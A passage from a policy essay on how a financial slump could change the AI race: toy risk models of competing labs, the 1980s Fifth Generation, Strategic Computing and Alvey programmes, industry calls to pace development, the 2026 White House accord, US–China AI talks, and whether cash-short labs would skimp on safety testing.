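In every column, going from five labs to two lowers the risk if enmity doubles but raises it if enmity triples. State control might also make labs more secretive. If five labs that knew each other's capabilities became two that knew only their own, the risk would rise from 51% to 58% even if enmity only doubled. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

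*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy also makes public debate about the dangers harder, an effect the model does not include. The paper also suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable, which would correspond to a high value of *e*.

The enmity values are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single finish line, which Kahl disputes, and it leaves out money. A slump could also change µ. If a shortage of compute made the labs more evenly matched, cutting safety would be more likely to decide the winner. When nobody knows any team's capability, lowering µ from 1 to 0.7 raises the risk for two labs with an enmity of 0.6 from 17% to 42%.

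### State programmes when AI failed in the 1980s

Governments have already been through one commercial AI bust. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason by logic and understand human language. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the project.

Japan's Fifth Generation computing plan alarmed other governments long before it had produced anything. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response. Its goals included a driverless vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. The agency spent about $1 billion in ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Britain began the Alvey programme the same year, with £350 million over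 five years for chips, software and AI, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest.

Companies were also buying AI at the time, mostly "expert systems", which applied rules collected from human specialists. Many of these systems ran on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. The market for these computers collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could run the same software for less. Many companies found that expert systems were costly to maintain and failed in situations their rules did not cover.

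Governments did not replace the lost business. Jack Schwartz, the new head of computing research at DARPA, cut AI funding sharply and favoured fast parallel computers instead. Britain let its Alvey programme end and turned down proposals for a larger successor. Japan continued its project until 1992, but it produced no commercially successful computer, and the ministry gave the software away.

Governments could have afforded to replace the commercial AI market in 1987 but chose not to, which counts against the idea that frightened governments will always take over when investors leave. The three programmes together cost about $250 million a year. The four largest American hyperscalers plan to spend nearly 3,000 times as much in 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

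But the reasons for fear had also weakened. Japan's project was not producing the computers that Washington had worried about, and by the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed. Washington had lost interest in one way of competing with Japan, but it still wanted to compete in other technologies. In the year the Lisp market failed, American chipmakers set up Sematech, a research consortium that the Pentagon helped fund.

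### Losing money and losing belief

In the 1980s governments lost faith in AI at about the same time as customers did. A credit squeeze in the late 2020s might not make governments lose faith again. Ferguson describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any computer running the system. An intelligence agency would want a model that could do this even if its maker's shares had lost 80% of their value.

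Washington and Beijing might lose faith in AI for different reasons. According to Transformer, Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, and want it to help the economy and make up for an ageing population. If factories and hospitals gained little from AI, Beijing would have less reason to keep paying for it. American officials talk more about dominance, so weak productivity figures might matter less to them. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because Beijing also has security concerns. Ferguson thinks it rationally fears American cyberattacks, and that fear would remain even if Chinese factories gained little from AI over a decade.

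If the technology stalled, the race would probably ease in both countries, as it did after 1987. If only the money disappeared, governments would probably concentrate on a few projects with military uses. AI would then develop more slowly overall, though the pressure on those projects might increase.

### The calls to slow down came during a boom

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI takes over more of the work of building AI. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. Both appeals came before the Nasdaq reached its record on October 6, so falling American share prices can't explain them.

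Amodei gave more detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

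The White House chose something weaker. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to IANS, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

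The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. In the 75% scenario, requiring every lab to put a quarter of its compute into safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe only to about 54%, while the common rule on capability research reduces it to about 4%. Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its competitors only partly match its slowdown.

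A slump could split the companies that now support pacing. A lab with 15 months of cash might oppose a rule requiring a 90-day wait, even if its leaders thought the rule was wise, because the wait would use up a fifth of that cash. A richer company could afford to wait, and might welcome a rule that its weaker competitors could not survive. But a lab short of cash could also benefit from a limit on how much compute anyone may use, since it could no longer afford a spending contest.

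### Would a slump help the United States and China agree?

The two governments made some progress on AI in 2026, though none of it limits how fast either may develop the technology. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the dialogue channels announced at the May summit uncertain. In September the governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

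Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, he announced their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or who would monitor it. They would first have to decide what counts as a major military action.

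Falling share prices don't explain these talks well either. Chinese shares had been falling since July, but American shares were close to their record at the time of the September summit. Officials said the talks were meant to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings.

Trump has firmly resisted limits on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, while Chinese President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A slump that threatened America's lead could make Trump more reluctant to accept limits.

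In a slump, governments would give up less by agreeing to limits, because a promise not to build a $100 billion cluster of chips is a small concession if nobody will lend the money for it. Ferguson adds that the United States has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and that by 2036 interest is projected to cost twice as much as defence. He concludes that the country cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race with anyone. A recession would strengthen that argument by cutting tax revenue.

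The effect on bargaining is less clear. Ferguson points out that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on nuclear weapons until it had caught up with the United States. He thinks China needs an agreement sooner because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. If an American slump let China catch up, Beijing might be more willing to negotiate as an equal, as the Soviets were. But it would also have less to fear from the United States, and might prefer to wait until it was ahead.

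A slump that hurt both countries about equally would probably give an agreement its best chance, because neither could then expect to win by waiting for the other to run out of money. Disputes over chips could still get in the way. Washington tightened its export controls a few days before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

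### Would labs short of money cut safety work?

A company can be under more pressure to hurry when the industry as a whole slows. A lab that falls behind during a boom can usually raise more money and try again, but in a slump its next model may decide whether it survives.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence of how people behave in this position. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice offered a chance to catch up. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to take it. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a game don't face lawsuits or have colleagues who might resign, so the size of the effect in a real lab could be quite different.

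Cutting safety research would save a lab relatively little money. In Gan's model, safety research uses 5% of compute, so a lab that had lost 30% of its compute could not make up the loss by closing its safety team. Closing the team could still do a lot of damage, because under the model's assumptions, a lab with no dedicated safety research learns how to make its AI systems safer only half as fast.

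Skipping tests is more tempting because it saves time. Suppose a lab with $50 billion of annual revenue expects a new model to increase that revenue by 10%. Each month of testing then delays about $400 million of revenue. A profitable company can wait, but a lab that has to show investors higher revenue by the end of the quarter may decide that two weeks of tests are enough.

Some things would still encourage labs to be careful. Banks and hospitals don't want to buy unreliable models, and a lab that caused a serious accident during a slump might never raise money again. If a cash-rich company bought a struggling lab, the lab's researchers might also get more time for testing than they had when it was independent.

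The independent labs that are behind and short of cash therefore seem most likely to cut corners. The White House accord would do little to stop them, since they could shorten an audit or ignore its findings without penalty. But if a lab needed a government's help, the government could make outside testing a condition of a loan or a large contract, and withhold payment until the lab had fixed the problems the testers found.
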